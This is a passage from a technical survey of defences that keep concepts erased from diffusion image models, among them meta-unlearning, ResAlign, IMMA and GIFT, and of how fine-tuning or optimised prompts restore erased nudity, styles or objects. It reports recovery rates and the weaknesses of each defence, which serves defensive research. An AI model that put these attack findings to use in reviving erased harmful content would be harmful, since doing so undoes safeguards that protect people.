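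AdvUnlearn works well against hostile prompts. The attack from *To Generate or Not?* recovered Van Gogh's style in 36% of cases from an ESD model and 2% from an AdvUnlearn model. For churches, the rates were 60% and 6%. The AdvUnlearn model's image quality stayed close to the original model's. A stronger attack, which optimises a text vector directly instead of choosing words, still recovered Van Gogh's style from AdvUnlearn in 28% of cases and churches in 36%.

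But the weights stay fixed during the attacker's search. In the toy model of a gate and a feature, erasure had set the gate to 0, so the output was 0 for every input. No prompt could have produced a golf ball, and the model would have scored perfectly on a test with hostile prompts. Three training steps on golf balls still opened the gate to 0.784. Testing prompts at one setting of the weights therefore doesn't measure resistance to fine-tuning, which depends on how the model behaves as the weights change.

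AdvUnlearn can also presumably be undone without any training, because it leaves the denoising network unchanged and anyone who has the original text encoder can put it back. Zhang and colleagues count being able to swap the encoder as an advantage, because the one they trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 also protects version 1.5.

Gao and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned a model from which nudity had been erased with RECE, a method that also trains against hostile inputs. After 300 steps, the share of test images showing nudity rose from 4.9% to 22.5%. This is only moderate evidence that an erasure can resist prompts and still be undone by fine-tuning, because RECE wasn't very resistant to prompts to begin with. Optimised prompts succeeded against it 64.8% of the time. It also recovered less than any of the other five erasures they fine-tuned. The evidence is clearer that protection against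 fine-tuning doesn't extend to prompts, since adding meta-unlearning, which trains against changes to the weights, cut the rate after fine-tuning to between 13% and 16%, but hostile prompts still succeeded 62.7% of the time.

AdvUnlearn is a sharper example, although the fine-tuning data was harmless. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a model erased with AdvUnlearn produced inappropriate images 1.8% of the time before fine-tuning, 10.4% after training on one dataset and 29.8% after another. The unerased model's rate was 36.0%. After training on the second dataset, plain ESD, which has no adversarial training, had a lower rate than AdvUnlearn, at 22.1%.

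*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks eleven methods and gives a more mixed ranking. After full fine-tuning on general harmless pictures, RECE was the most stable, while AdvUnlearn came second to last and STEREO, another method that trains against hostile inputs, came third to last. UCE, the method RECE builds on, came second without an adversarial step, so RECE's stability probably comes from the way UCE edits the attention matrices. Strong or weak resistance to prompts seems to be a poor guide to how well a method resists weight changes.

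### Rehearsing the attack on the weights

Meta-unlearning takes its name from meta-learning, which looks for weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. Gao and colleagues use the same nested loops for the opposite purpose. They look for weights that don't show the erased concept and from which a model relearns it slowly. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The developer copies the current weights $\theta$ and draws a batch $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}$ from the forget set.
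2. In the inner loop, she fine-tunes the copy on that batch for $M$ steps of size $\tau$, as an attacker would. With one step, $\theta^{\text{FT}} = \theta - \tau\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}})$.
3. She measures the damage with a "meta objective", evaluated on the attacked copy.
4. In the outer loop, she works out how a small change to the original $\theta$ would have changed that measurement, updates $\theta$ accordingly and discards the copy.

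The method builds on an existing erasure technique. With ESD or SDD, each outer step also includes the usual erasure loss. With UCE or RECE, which calculate their edits directly, the developer erases the concept first and then trains against the simulated attacker.

The meta objective, which the outer loop minimises, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta^{\text{FT}};\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}) - \zeta\,\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta^{\text{FT}};\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})\big]$$

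The first part is low when the attacked copy still draws the erased concept badly. The bracket, which is the self-destruction part, is the increase in the retain loss that the attack causes, and $\zeta$ sets its weight. Training the model on golf balls should then make it worse at drawing related things, such as golf clubs or lawns. The bracket subtracts the retain loss before the attack because otherwise the developer could lower the objective by releasing a model that draws everything badly.

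The first part has no lower limit, because a model's error on golf balls can always grow. Yuan and colleagues blamed losses of this kind for unstable erasures. Gao and colleagues limited the problem by giving the meta objective a small weight, 0.05 or 0.1, when they combined it with ESD or SDD.

### From the objective to two gradients

A first-order expansion shows what the meta objective does to the released weights. Write $g_{\text{forget}}$ and $g_{\text{retain}}$ for the gradients of the loss on the two sets, both taken at $\theta$. As with any small gradient step, one attack step changes the losses by about

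$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} \approx -\tau\,\|g_{\text{forget}}\|^2, \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \approx -\tau\, g_{\text{forget}}^{\top}g_{\text{retain}}$$

Putting these into the meta objective, and writing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ for the ordinary training loss on the forget batch before the attack, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}} \approx -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \tau\,\|g_{\text{forget}}\|^2 + \tau\zeta\, g_{\text{forget}}^{\top}g_{\text{retain}}$$

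The first term is ordinary erasure: it raises the loss on golf balls before any attack. The second term makes the forget gradient small, so each attack step achieves less. The third pushes the dot product of the two gradients below zero, so that the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. An attack step that makes the model better at generating golf balls then makes it worse at generating the retained material.

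If an ordinary erased model has a forget gradient of (2, 0) and a retain gradient of (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, one attack step with a step size of 0.1 lowers the forget loss by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the retain loss by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Relearning golf balls therefore also makes the rest of the model slightly better. If meta-unlearning changes the gradients to (0.5, 0) and (−1, 1), which are 135 degrees apart, a step with the same step size lowers the forget loss by only 0.025 and raises the retain loss by 0.05.

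The attacker could respond by taking steps 16 times as large. By the same arithmetic, she would regain her 0.4 reduction in the forget loss, but the retain loss would rise by 0.8. The expansion is not reliable for a step that big, but it shows why the method needs both terms. A small gradient alone would be weak protection, because an attacker can raise the learning rate, and common optimisers such as Adam enlarge small gradients automatically. With the obtuse angle, taking a larger step to reduce the forget loss also raises the retain loss more.

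The two terms also conflict. The damage per step is proportional to the length of the forget gradient, so if that gradient shrank to zero, the attack would achieve nothing at first, but it would cause no self-destruction either.

Evidence that real gradients turn in this way is limited. Gao and colleagues tracked the product of the two gradients over 100 steps of UCE-based meta-unlearning, after scaling both to a standard length. The values were noisy, and the fitted line sloped downwards. However, they trained only the first cross-attention layer, and a downward slope does not establish that the product became negative, as self-destruction requires.

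### Cartoon characters, painters and golf balls

The experiments with harmless concepts used SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gao and colleagues erased two cartoon characters, SpongeBob and Snoopy, and the styles of two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan. They used ESD-u ($\eta = 1$), with and without the meta objective. The attacker then fine-tuned each model for 100 steps on pictures of the erased concept generated by FLUX.1. The rehearsal had used pictures from Stable Diffusion models, so the defence did not simply memorise the attacker's data.

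Before the attack, neither version drew the characters or imitated the styles, and both could still draw a mountain or a cat. After the attack, the ordinary erased model produced all four concepts again and the meta-unlearned one did not. However, the results are only a few example pictures per concept, with no success rates. They show that the defence can work on SDXL, but a model that relearned Snoopy in one image out of ten could have produced the same examples.

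Aladawi and colleagues independently tested meta-unlearning on harmless concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They added it to ESD-u and ran their ten-stage curriculum of related subjects, using the usual two thresholds for revival.

| Erased concept | Measure | ESD-u | ESD-u with meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf balls | Revival point | stage 1 | none |
| Golf balls | Highest recognition | 75.0% | 22.5% |
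| Van Gogh's style | Revival point | stage 6 | stage 7 |
| Van Gogh's style | Highest recognition | 71.4% | 35.2% |

This result is stronger support for the method than the SDXL pictures, because it comes from a team promoting its own defence and the fine-tuning data differed from the data meta-unlearning simulates. The curriculum trains on neighbours of the concept instead of the concept itself. The one-stage delay for Van Gogh understates the defence's effect, because the peak also fell by half, to just above the 30% threshold.

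Aladawi and colleagues again point out that styles depend on more parts of the network than objects do. They think this leaves more ways to restore a style than a simulated attack can cover. That is plausible, but results from one style and one object aren't enough to establish it.

### Six erasure methods and up to 300 steps

Gao and colleagues give scores only for nudity, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They combined meta-unlearning with six erasure methods: SDD, UCE, RECE and three versions of ESD. ESD-f trains all the weights, and the final number in each ESD name is the erasure strength $\eta$. They fine-tuned each model on two sets of pictures showing the erased material and on one harmless set of pets, furniture, houses and trees, and tested after 50, 100, 200 and 300 steps. The table gives the share of test images in which a detector found nudity, first without and then with meta-unlearning.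 The two middle columns cover the more varied harmful set. The unerased model scored 97.2%.

| Erasure | Before fine-tuning | Harmful set, 50 steps | Harmful set, 300 steps | Harmless set, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 8.5 | 34.5 / 26.1 | 14.8 / 4.2 |
| ESD-u-3 | 3.5 / 0.0 | 26.8 / 3.5 | 33.8 / 26.8 | 6.3 / 2.8 |
| ESD-f-3 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 2.1 | 55.6 / 33.1 | 14.8 / 5.6 |
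| SDD | 1.4 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 20.4 | 54.2 / 48.6 | 18.3 / 7.8 |
| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 36.6 / 24.7 | 36.6 / 25.4 | 26.8 / 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 16.2 / 7.0 | 22.5 / 13.4 | 7.8 / 5.6 |

Meta-unlearning gave the lower rate in all 48 comparisons on the two harmful sets, a pattern so consistent that it is almost certainly not due to chance. A single gap of six points, such as SDD's at 300 steps, could be due to chance, because the test appears to have used only 142 images (all the rates are multiples of 0.7%).

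The defence mostly delays recovery. With ESD-f-3, the meta-unlearned model showed almost no recovery after 50 steps but reached 26.1% after 100, not far below the 32.4% that the ordinary model had reached after 50. With SDD, the defended model reached 45.1% after 100 steps, above the ordinary model's rate after 50. In these cases the attacker needs perhaps twice as many steps, which adds minutes to the attack. The defended RECE model recovered more slowly, and after 200 steps its rate was still slightly below the ordinary version's after 50. None of these runs lasted beyond 300 steps, and none included a control model that had never learned the concept, so they can't show how close any model came to true removal.

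Resurgence after harmless fine-tuning also fell, most clearly for UCE. Part of the drop comes from a better starting point, because the meta objective's first term strengthens the erasure. In the ESD-u-3 models, the rate rose by 2.8 points with or without meta-unlearning. The starting figures also vary between experiments. After the same 1,000 training steps, ESD-u-1 with meta-unlearning starts at 0% in the main results but between 6% and 7% in a test of different weights for the two objectives.

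The defence does little harm to image quality before an attack. On 10,000 ordinary captions, FID got slightly worse for four of the six erasures and better for two. It worsened most for UCE, from 17.59 to 19.20, and improved most for ESD-f-3, from 21.38 to 18.54. CLIP scores changed by less than half a point, except for SDD, whose score rose by 1.3.

Gao and colleagues report FID and CLIP scores only for models that have not been attacked. A lower nudity rate after an attack could therefore mean that the model relearned nudity slowly, or that it self-destructed, relearning nudity but producing images too damaged for the detector to recognise it. Either outcome would hinder the attacker.

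### A rehearsal one step long

The main experiments seem to have used a single inner step. In a separate test on ESD-u-3, $M = 1$ gave a rate of 26.8% after harmful fine-tuning, the same as the main result. Using more inner steps made protection worse, although it brings the simulation closer to real attacks, which take hundreds of steps. The rate was 28.2% with three inner steps and 32.4% with five, which was barely better than plain ESD-u-3 at 300 steps. The expansion does not predict this, because in it $M$ small steps act like one step of size $M\tau$, which should put more pressure on both gradients. Image quality improved with more inner steps, so perhaps they changed the model less. Gao and colleagues do not explain the result.

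Another result suggests that the damage is concentrated in the part of the attack that was simulated during training. Gao and colleagues followed a related harmless concept, "woman", through the first 12 steps of an attack on a UCE-based model. After one step, the image had no human features. Over the following steps, the model regained the ability to draw women, although the quality remained low. If this is typical, self-destruction does the most damage at the start of an attack, and further training repairs some of it. A preservation term, which this attack lacked, would push towards repair from the beginning.

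Li and colleagues, who developed the rival method ResAlign, fine-tuned a meta-unlearned model on two harmless datasets for 200 steps. It then produced inappropriate images at rates of 11.3% and 15.2%, which were lower than ESD's 16.6% and 22.1% but well above any rate in Gao and colleagues' own harmless test. Li and colleagues suggest that simulating fine-tuning with one fixed dataset and configuration generalises poorly, and ResAlign varies both. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* reports overfitting to the simulated attacker in four related defences, though meta-unlearning was not among them.

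Li and colleagues also criticise meta-unlearning for a mathematical shortcut. Changing the released weights changes the attacker's result in two ways. It moves her starting point, and it alters the gradient she follows from there. The second effect depends on $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the forget loss, and a common approximation leaves it out. For the term that shrinks the forget gradient, the full calculation and the shortcut give, to leading order,

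$$\nabla\big(\tau\|g_{\text{forget}}\|^2\big) = 2\tau H g_{\text{forget}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau H g_{\text{forget}}$$

so the shortcut would halve the pressure towards slow relearning. It is doubtful that the criticism applies. Gao and colleagues describe differentiating through the attacker's gradient as well, which is the full calculation, and Aladawi and colleagues likewise list nested second-order gradients among the method's costs.

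Those compute requirements are modest by the standards of image generators. Aladawi and colleagues estimate that meta-unlearning takes about two hours and more than 40 GB of graphics memory for Stable Diffusion 1.4. That is much longer than UCE's one minute but far less than the 150,000 GPU-hours of retraining, and the developer only has to do it once per release. AdvUnlearn may well take longer. Its standard version runs 1,000 iterations at 78.6 seconds each, which takes about 22 hours, and a faster version with a weaker simulated attack takes between three and four hours.

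Memory is the tighter limit. Differentiating through the inner loop requires storing every inner step, so memory use grows with $M$. Even if longer rehearsals did improve protection, a rehearsal of 300 steps would not fit in the memory of ordinary hardware.

### Does self-destruction spare honest users?

A defence that damages models during fine-tuning might also harm people who fine-tune them with no interest in the erased concept. Gao and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning meta-unlearned SDXL models on the harmless set for 100 steps. Afterwards, the models generated images as well as the ordinary erased ones did, and the team concluded that they had not self-destructed. The evidence is again only a few images, and their subjects had little to do with the erased concept.

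Honest fine-tuning is more likely to damage the model when its subject is related to the erased concept. The meta objective controls the angle between the forget and retain gradients, but it has no term for the gradient of an honest user's data. In the worked example, the defended model's retain gradient was (−1, 1) and its forget gradient, for golf balls, was (0.5, 0). If the potter's pictures have the gradient (−0.2, 0.6), the dot product with the retain gradient is 0.8, so a step of 0.1 lowers the retain loss by 0.08 and her model improves. If a shop that sells golf clubs fine-tunes the same model, its gradient might be (0.4, 0.2), which is much closer to the forget gradient. The dot product is then −0.2, so each step of 0.1 raises the retain loss by 0.02, through the same mechanism that an attacker triggers.

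Aladawi and colleagues object that self-destruction "cannot distinguish malicious from legitimate adaptation". This is too broad, since Gao and colleagues' pictures suggest that the model tolerates unrelated data. They may be right about closely related data, which their golf ball experiment came close to testing. They trained a meta-unlearned model on harmless material closely related to golf balls, of the kind a golf shop would use. But they measured only whether golf balls came back, so it is unclear whether the model learned its new subjects or lost others. The 22.5% peak could reflect an undamaged model from which golf balls were still erased, or a damaged one that had become worse at drawing anything round and white.

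Before release, a developer could check whether the defence hinders honest users by fine-tuning the meta-unlearned model and an ordinary erased one on the same images of golf clubs. If it doesn't, both models should learn to draw the clubs equally well and keep the same quality on everything else.

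## Preparing for many kinds of fine-tuning: ResAlign and model immunisation

A defence trained by simulating one attack may work only against that attack. Li and colleagues trained one version of ResAlign by simulating only full fine-tuning and another by simulating only LoRA. The first version produced inappropriate images 2.8% of the time after real full fine-tuning, but 8.4% after LoRA. The second had the opposite weakness, with 4.5% after LoRA and 9.6% after full fine-tuning. A third version, trained by simulating both, scored 3.0% and 5.1%. It also had the lowest rates of the three after fine-tuning with two methods that had not been simulated in training any of them.

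### Average harm and worst-case harm

Let $C$ stand for one possible fine-tuning run, including its pictures, method and settings. Let $\text{Tune}(\theta, C)$ be the weights that this run produces from the released weights $\theta$, and let $H$ measure the harm, for example the share of images that show a golf ball. A developer who wants protection against many runs can minimise either the average harm or the worst harm:

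$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{C\sim p}\,[H(\text{Tune}(\theta,C))] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta\; \max_{C\in S}\, H(\text{Tune}(\theta,C))$$

Here $p$ gives the probability of each run, and $S$ is the set of runs an attacker could carry out. Both versions also need a term that keeps the model useful.

Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of fine-tuning run. Model A draws golf balls in 2% of images after any of the first nine and in 90% after the tenth, while model B draws them in 15% after any of the ten. A developer who minimises average harm releases A, which averages 10.8% to B's 15%. A developer who minimises worst-case harm releases B, because A can reach 90%.

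Average harm is a reasonable measure for honest users, who are not looking for the weak point, but an adversary needs only one run that works. If she picks kinds of run at random, she has a 65% chance of hitting model A's weak point within ten attempts and a 90% chance within 22.

Considering the worst case is of little use without a limit on the attacker's effort, because an attacker with enough pictures and computing power can teach a model almost anything. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which deals with language models, therefore assumes an attacker who controls the training settings but has a limited training budget.

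### What ResAlign minimises

ResAlign, which Li and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, minimises average harm. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{R}(\theta) + \beta\,\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

The first term is low when the model draws the unwanted material badly. The second term, $\mathcal{R}$, measures how far the model's noise predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. The bracketed term measures how much harm a simulated fine-tuning run restores, where $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are the weights after that run.

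Collecting terms gives the harm before fine-tuning a weight of $1-\beta$ and the harm afterwards a weight of $\beta$. One test with harmless fine-tuning data showed that both terms matter. The rate of inappropriate images after fine-tuning was 9.4% with $\beta = 0.1$, 1.7% with $\beta = 0.9$ and 16.0% with $\beta = 1$, which ignores the harm before fine-tuning.

To lower the last term, the developer has to know how a small change in the released weights would change the fine-tuned ones. If fine-tuning takes $T$ gradient steps of size $s$, the chain rule gives

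$$\frac{\partial\theta_{\text{FT}}}{\partial\theta} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}(I - sH_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at step $t$. Storing every step takes so much memory that Li and colleagues could fit only three on a single A100 graphics card for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### The Moreau envelope

ResAlign avoids this by treating fine-tuning as an implicit optimisation problem. It describes the fine-tuned weights by a condition they should satisfy instead of by the steps that led to them. Fine-tuning usually starts from a good model and doesn't move it far, so the result should be a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying near the released weights:

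$$\theta_{\text{FT}} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how far the weights may move. Strictly, the Moreau envelope is the lowest value that this expression can take for a given $\theta$, and ResAlign uses the weights at which it takes that value. The gradient there must be zero, so

$$\theta_{\text{FT}} = \theta - \gamma\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})$$

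This looks like a single gradient step of size $\gamma$, except that it uses the gradient at the end of the step. Write $g$ for the gradient of the harm loss at the fine-tuned weights, $H$ for the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at the same point, and $x$ for the gradient that the developer wants, which is taken with respect to the released weights. Differentiating the condition gives

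$$(I + \gamma H)\,x = g$$

In directions where the fine-tuning loss is steeply curved, training pulls the weights to nearly the same place wherever they start. Changing the released weights in these directions therefore has little effect after fine-tuning, and the formula shrinks $g$. In flat directions, a change to the released weights remains after fine-tuning, so the formula leaves $g$ almost unchanged.

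ResAlign solves the equation approximately by starting from $x_0 = 0$ and repeating $x_{k+1} = g - \gamma H x_k$ five times. With one weight, $g = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and a curvature of 0.5, the values are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, and the exact answer is 0.667. Each repetition needs only the product of $H$ with a vector, which standard software can calculate without building the whole matrix. The developer can discard the intermediate steps of the simulated run and keep only its final weights.

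A cruder shortcut stops after the first repetition and uses $x = g$. Li and colleagues found that it took only slightly less time to train than the full method (50 minutes instead of 58) and led to a higher rate of inappropriate images after harmless fine-tuning (16% instead of 7%).

The method needs the repetitions to converge, which they do only if $\gamma$ times the curvature is smaller than 1 in every direction. If the curvature in the example were 1.2, they would swing more and more widely. Li and colleagues report that five repetitions are enough in practice, and that larger values of $\gamma$ make training less stable.

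The other assumption is that real fine-tuning ends near the compromise point, although nothing in the simulated runs pulls the weights towards their released values. With plain gradient descent, $T$ steps of size $s$ move the weights about as far as setting $\gamma = sT$ would. In the settings that ResAlign simulates, $sT$ is at most about 0.003, but ResAlign sets $\gamma$ to 1. The mismatch may be smaller with the Adam optimiser, which enlarges small gradients. The envelope probably helps more by correcting the gradient than by modelling fine-tuning accurately.

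### Sampling the fine-tuning runs

In each round of the outer loop, ResAlign simulates three short fine-tuning runs. For each run, it randomly chooses the pictures, learning rate, loss, optimiser and number of steps (between 5 and 30), and whether to use full fine-tuning or LoRA. The pool of pictures includes both harmless and unwanted material. ResAlign then averages the three gradients and updates the released weights.

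In one set of comparisons, this variety mattered more than the envelope. Without simulated fine-tuning, the rate after real harmless fine-tuning was 22.7%. Adding the envelope with fixed data and settings lowered it only to 18.3%. Varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the methods and settings as well lowered it to 1.9%. The result with the cruder shortcut suggests that the envelope helps more once the runs are varied.

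### ResAlign after harmless fine-tuning

For the main test, Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on either DreamBench++, which contains pictures for testing personalisation, or DiffusionDB, which contains pictures people generated with Stable Diffusion. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate images, averaged over three runs. For the unerased model, it was 36.0%.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
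|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| RECE | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| Meta-unlearning | not given | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

ResAlign has the lowest rate in every column. Its rate also stayed low for up to 500 steps of fine-tuning, although its training simulated at most 30. But much of its lead over RECE on DiffusionDB comes from having a lower rate before fine-tuning, since its rate then rose by 6.7 points and RECE's by 7.3. RECE doesn't simulate fine-tuning, yet it did better than meta-unlearning, which does.

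The protection also withstood other fine-tuning methods. After personalisation with DreamBooth, LoRA and two methods not included in the rehearsal, ResAlign models produced inappropriate images between 0.1% and 0.5% of the time. They learned their new subjects almost as well as the unerased model, scoring 0.861 compared with its 0.876 on a standard measure of resemblance to a particular dog. On SDXL, the rate of inappropriate images rose only from 3.3% to 5.9% after LoRA fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

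These low rates don't reflect the damage ResAlign can do to image quality. Its harm loss makes the model worse at predicting noise for unwanted pictures, which can produce distorted, mosaic-like images, sometimes even for harmless prompts that resemble unwanted ones. A detector won't flag a mosaic as inappropriate, so these images don't raise the rate. When Li and colleagues instead used ESD's loss, which leads to a normal picture of something else, the rate was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 11.8% after LoRA fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. The rise was still fairly small, but the final rate was much higher than with ResAlign's usual harm loss.

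Li and colleagues suggest that ResAlign works by moving the model to a flatter part of the harm loss. If fine-tuning adds a small random change $\xi$ of scale $\sigma$ to $d$ weights, with no preferred direction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\xi) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\text{Tr}\,\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$$

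The trace on the right adds up the curvature in all directions, so a flatter loss means less harm returns. But the assumption of random change is doubtful. Harmless fine-tuning restores erased concepts too regularly for its direction to be random, and the calculation drops the first-order term, which depends on that direction. Li and colleagues offer the calculation only as a qualitative explanation.

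ResAlign takes little time to train. Li and colleagues measured 58 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for ESD and about 12 hours for meta-unlearning, though Aladawi and colleagues estimated about 2 hours for the latter. ResAlign's memory use peaks at about 56 GB.

### ResAlign against deliberate relearning

When the fine-tuning data contains some of the unwanted material, all the models produce more of it. Li and colleagues found that most of the other methods approached the unerased model's rate once a fifth of the fine-tuning pictures were harmful, while ResAlign's rate stayed clearly lower at every proportion they tried.

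ResAlign's advantage shrinks when the fine-tuning data contains only harmful pictures. In one test, the attacker's loss also rewarded moving away from the released weights, in case the protection worked only near them. The rate reached about 24%, two thirds of the unerased model's rate, but Li and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning did about as well. They think perfect resistance may be impossible, because an attacker can always teach the model the erased concept as if it were new.

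*Erased but Recoverable* points out that ResAlign relies on representative examples of fine-tuning and may be less effective against unfamiliar ones. Rehearsing with a larger pool of methods does seem to help. It lowered the rate after fine-tuning with one newer variant of LoRA from 6.9% to 4.8%. But it only lowers the average, and an adversary can look for methods outside the pool.

### IMMA: preparing for a named method

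Model immunisation means preparing weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning works badly and harmless fine-tuning still works. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, start from a model erased with ESD and choose the adaptation method $\mathcal{A}$ that they expect an attacker to use, such as LoRA. They then solve

$$\max_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}(x_1;\theta,\phi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}(x_2;\theta,\phi)$$

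The attacker trains the weights $\phi$, which for LoRA are the small added matrices, on pictures $x_2$ of the protected concept. The developer changes the cross-attention weights so that the attacker's loss stays high on other pictures $x_1$ of the concept. Each simulated attack takes only one gradient step, but it starts where the previous one stopped, so the simulated attacker improves as training goes on. Without this continuity, a later attack learned the protected concept.

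Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA on ten kinds of object. The table shows recognition rates (%) for the erased object after brief LoRA training on it, and for the other nine objects before and after immunisation.

| Erased object | Relearned, ESD only | Relearned, with IMMA | Other objects, ESD only | Other objects, with IMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 22.4 | 0.0 | 56.4 | 36.7 |
| Church | 73.4 | 11.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
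| French horn | 80.2 | 0.4 | 64.9 | 57.6 |
| Average of all ten | 45.5 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 49.3 |

The protection is strong, but the model loses about 21 points on everything else, a limitation Zheng and Yeh acknowledge. Some of the apparent resistance to relearning golf balls may be due to the model becoming worse at drawing objects in general.

IMMA was less consistent at stopping DreamBooth from teaching the model a new subject. For one chair and one lighthouse, the immunised model ended up closer to the subject than an ordinary one did, even though it had been immunised against DreamBooth itself. Zheng and Yeh also immunised models against DreamBooth and attacked them with textual inversion, which learns only a new word vector, and then did the reverse. The protection carried over in their example pictures, but *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* later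 found that IMMA and three other defences overfit to the simulated attacker. In Li and colleagues' harmless fine-tuning test, IMMA scored 7.5% and 13.2%, better than meta-unlearning but slightly worse than RECE.

IMMA also protects only one concept at a time. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) introduces a successor, MIMA, that protects several. MIMA trains a separate copy of the model on each protected concept for a single step, merges the copies and then raises the merged model's loss on all the concepts. It uses the ordinary diffusion loss, so the developer doesn't have to specify an adaptation method. In one test, MIMA protected the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso together, while IMMA protected only Van Gogh's.

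### GIFT: no simulated attack

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, simulate no attacker at all. Their training alternates between two kinds of step. The inner step trains the whole denoising network on safe pictures with the usual loss. The outer step changes the cross-attention weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{immunise}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\text{protected concept}) + \beta\sum_j \|z_j - \epsilon_j\|^2$$

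The first part makes the model worse at the protected concept. The second part, representation noising, makes each layer's activity $z_j$ for that concept resemble random noise $\epsilon_j$ with the same mean and variance. It is included because a layer inside the network can hold information that never reaches the output. In the toy model of a gate and a feature, the first part closes the gate and the second is meant to destroy the feature.

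Abdalla and colleagues argue that taking the inner step first helps to protect safe concepts, because the outer gradient then includes a correction for what the inner step changed. The algebra is right, but any training that alternates between two losses produces such a correction. The published procedure does not differentiate through the inner step, so it is only loosely a nested optimisation.

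One experiment compared GIFT with IMMA by fine-tuning immunised models with DreamBooth on 26 objects. On the protected objects, GIFT's scores for resemblance and prompt matching generally fell between those of an undefended model and those of IMMA. On safe objects, GIFT scored close to the undefended model, while IMMA scored much lower. GIFT therefore protects less than IMMA but leaves the model more useful.

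In the Van Gogh test, a model erased with ESD relearned the style within 100 steps. The GIFT model produced noise until about step 600, then began to copy its training pictures without following the prompt. Given a prompt for a cat in Van Gogh's style, it produced an image that resembled Van Gogh's work but had no cat. An attacker who wants new pictures in the style has failed, though an artist might still object to the copies.

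GIFT does not simulate an attack, so it cannot overfit to one, but this does not guarantee protection against every attack. The evidence that it resists LoRA fine-tuning consists of example images. The method also needs representative pictures of the protected concept, covers only one concept at a time and can still damage safe concepts that look similar.

### Pan and colleagues: making relearning a new task

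Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a network to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, try to use it as a defence. They push the model's representations of clean and harmful images far apart, so that relearning the harmful ones becomes a new task that also damages the model's other abilities. The objective is

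$$-\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_\theta(\text{clean})] + \mathbb{E}\,[\log p_\theta(\text{harmful})] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

The first two terms preserve clean images and make harmful ones less likely. The contrastive term $\mathcal{L}_c$ pulls the predictions for harmful prompts towards their own centre and away from the centre of the predictions for clean prompts. The method has two versions. Latent transformation trains harmful prompts towards altered compressed images, and noise guidance adds noise with a shifted mean to the harmful training images.

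Pan and colleagues applied both versions to a model from which ESD had erased sexual content, then fine-tuned the defended and undefended models on harmful pictures for 20 steps. The rate of inappropriate images rose from 25% to 34% with ESD alone, but fell from 26% to 19% with latent transformation and from 22% to 20% with noise guidance. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the falls could be chance, but neither defended model got worse, unlike the model with ESD alone.

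As expected, harmful fine-tuning also damaged the defended model's image quality. Its FID worsened from 19.39 to 23.09, while the ESD model's went from 17.65 to 18.32. This is a mild penalty for the attacker. Longer defensive training gave much stronger protection, with a rate of at most 4% during 200 steps of harmful fine-tuning, but the model's FID was already 30.15 before any attack.

Li and colleagues' retest was less favourable. After harmless fine-tuning, the two versions produced inappropriate images between 22% and 28% of the time, more than ESD alone did on the same data. Before fine-tuning, the latent transformation version had an FID of 31.7 and the noise guidance version had an FID of 47.2. Li and colleagues developed a competing method, but they used the official code for the retest.

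### An adversarial order in the inner loop

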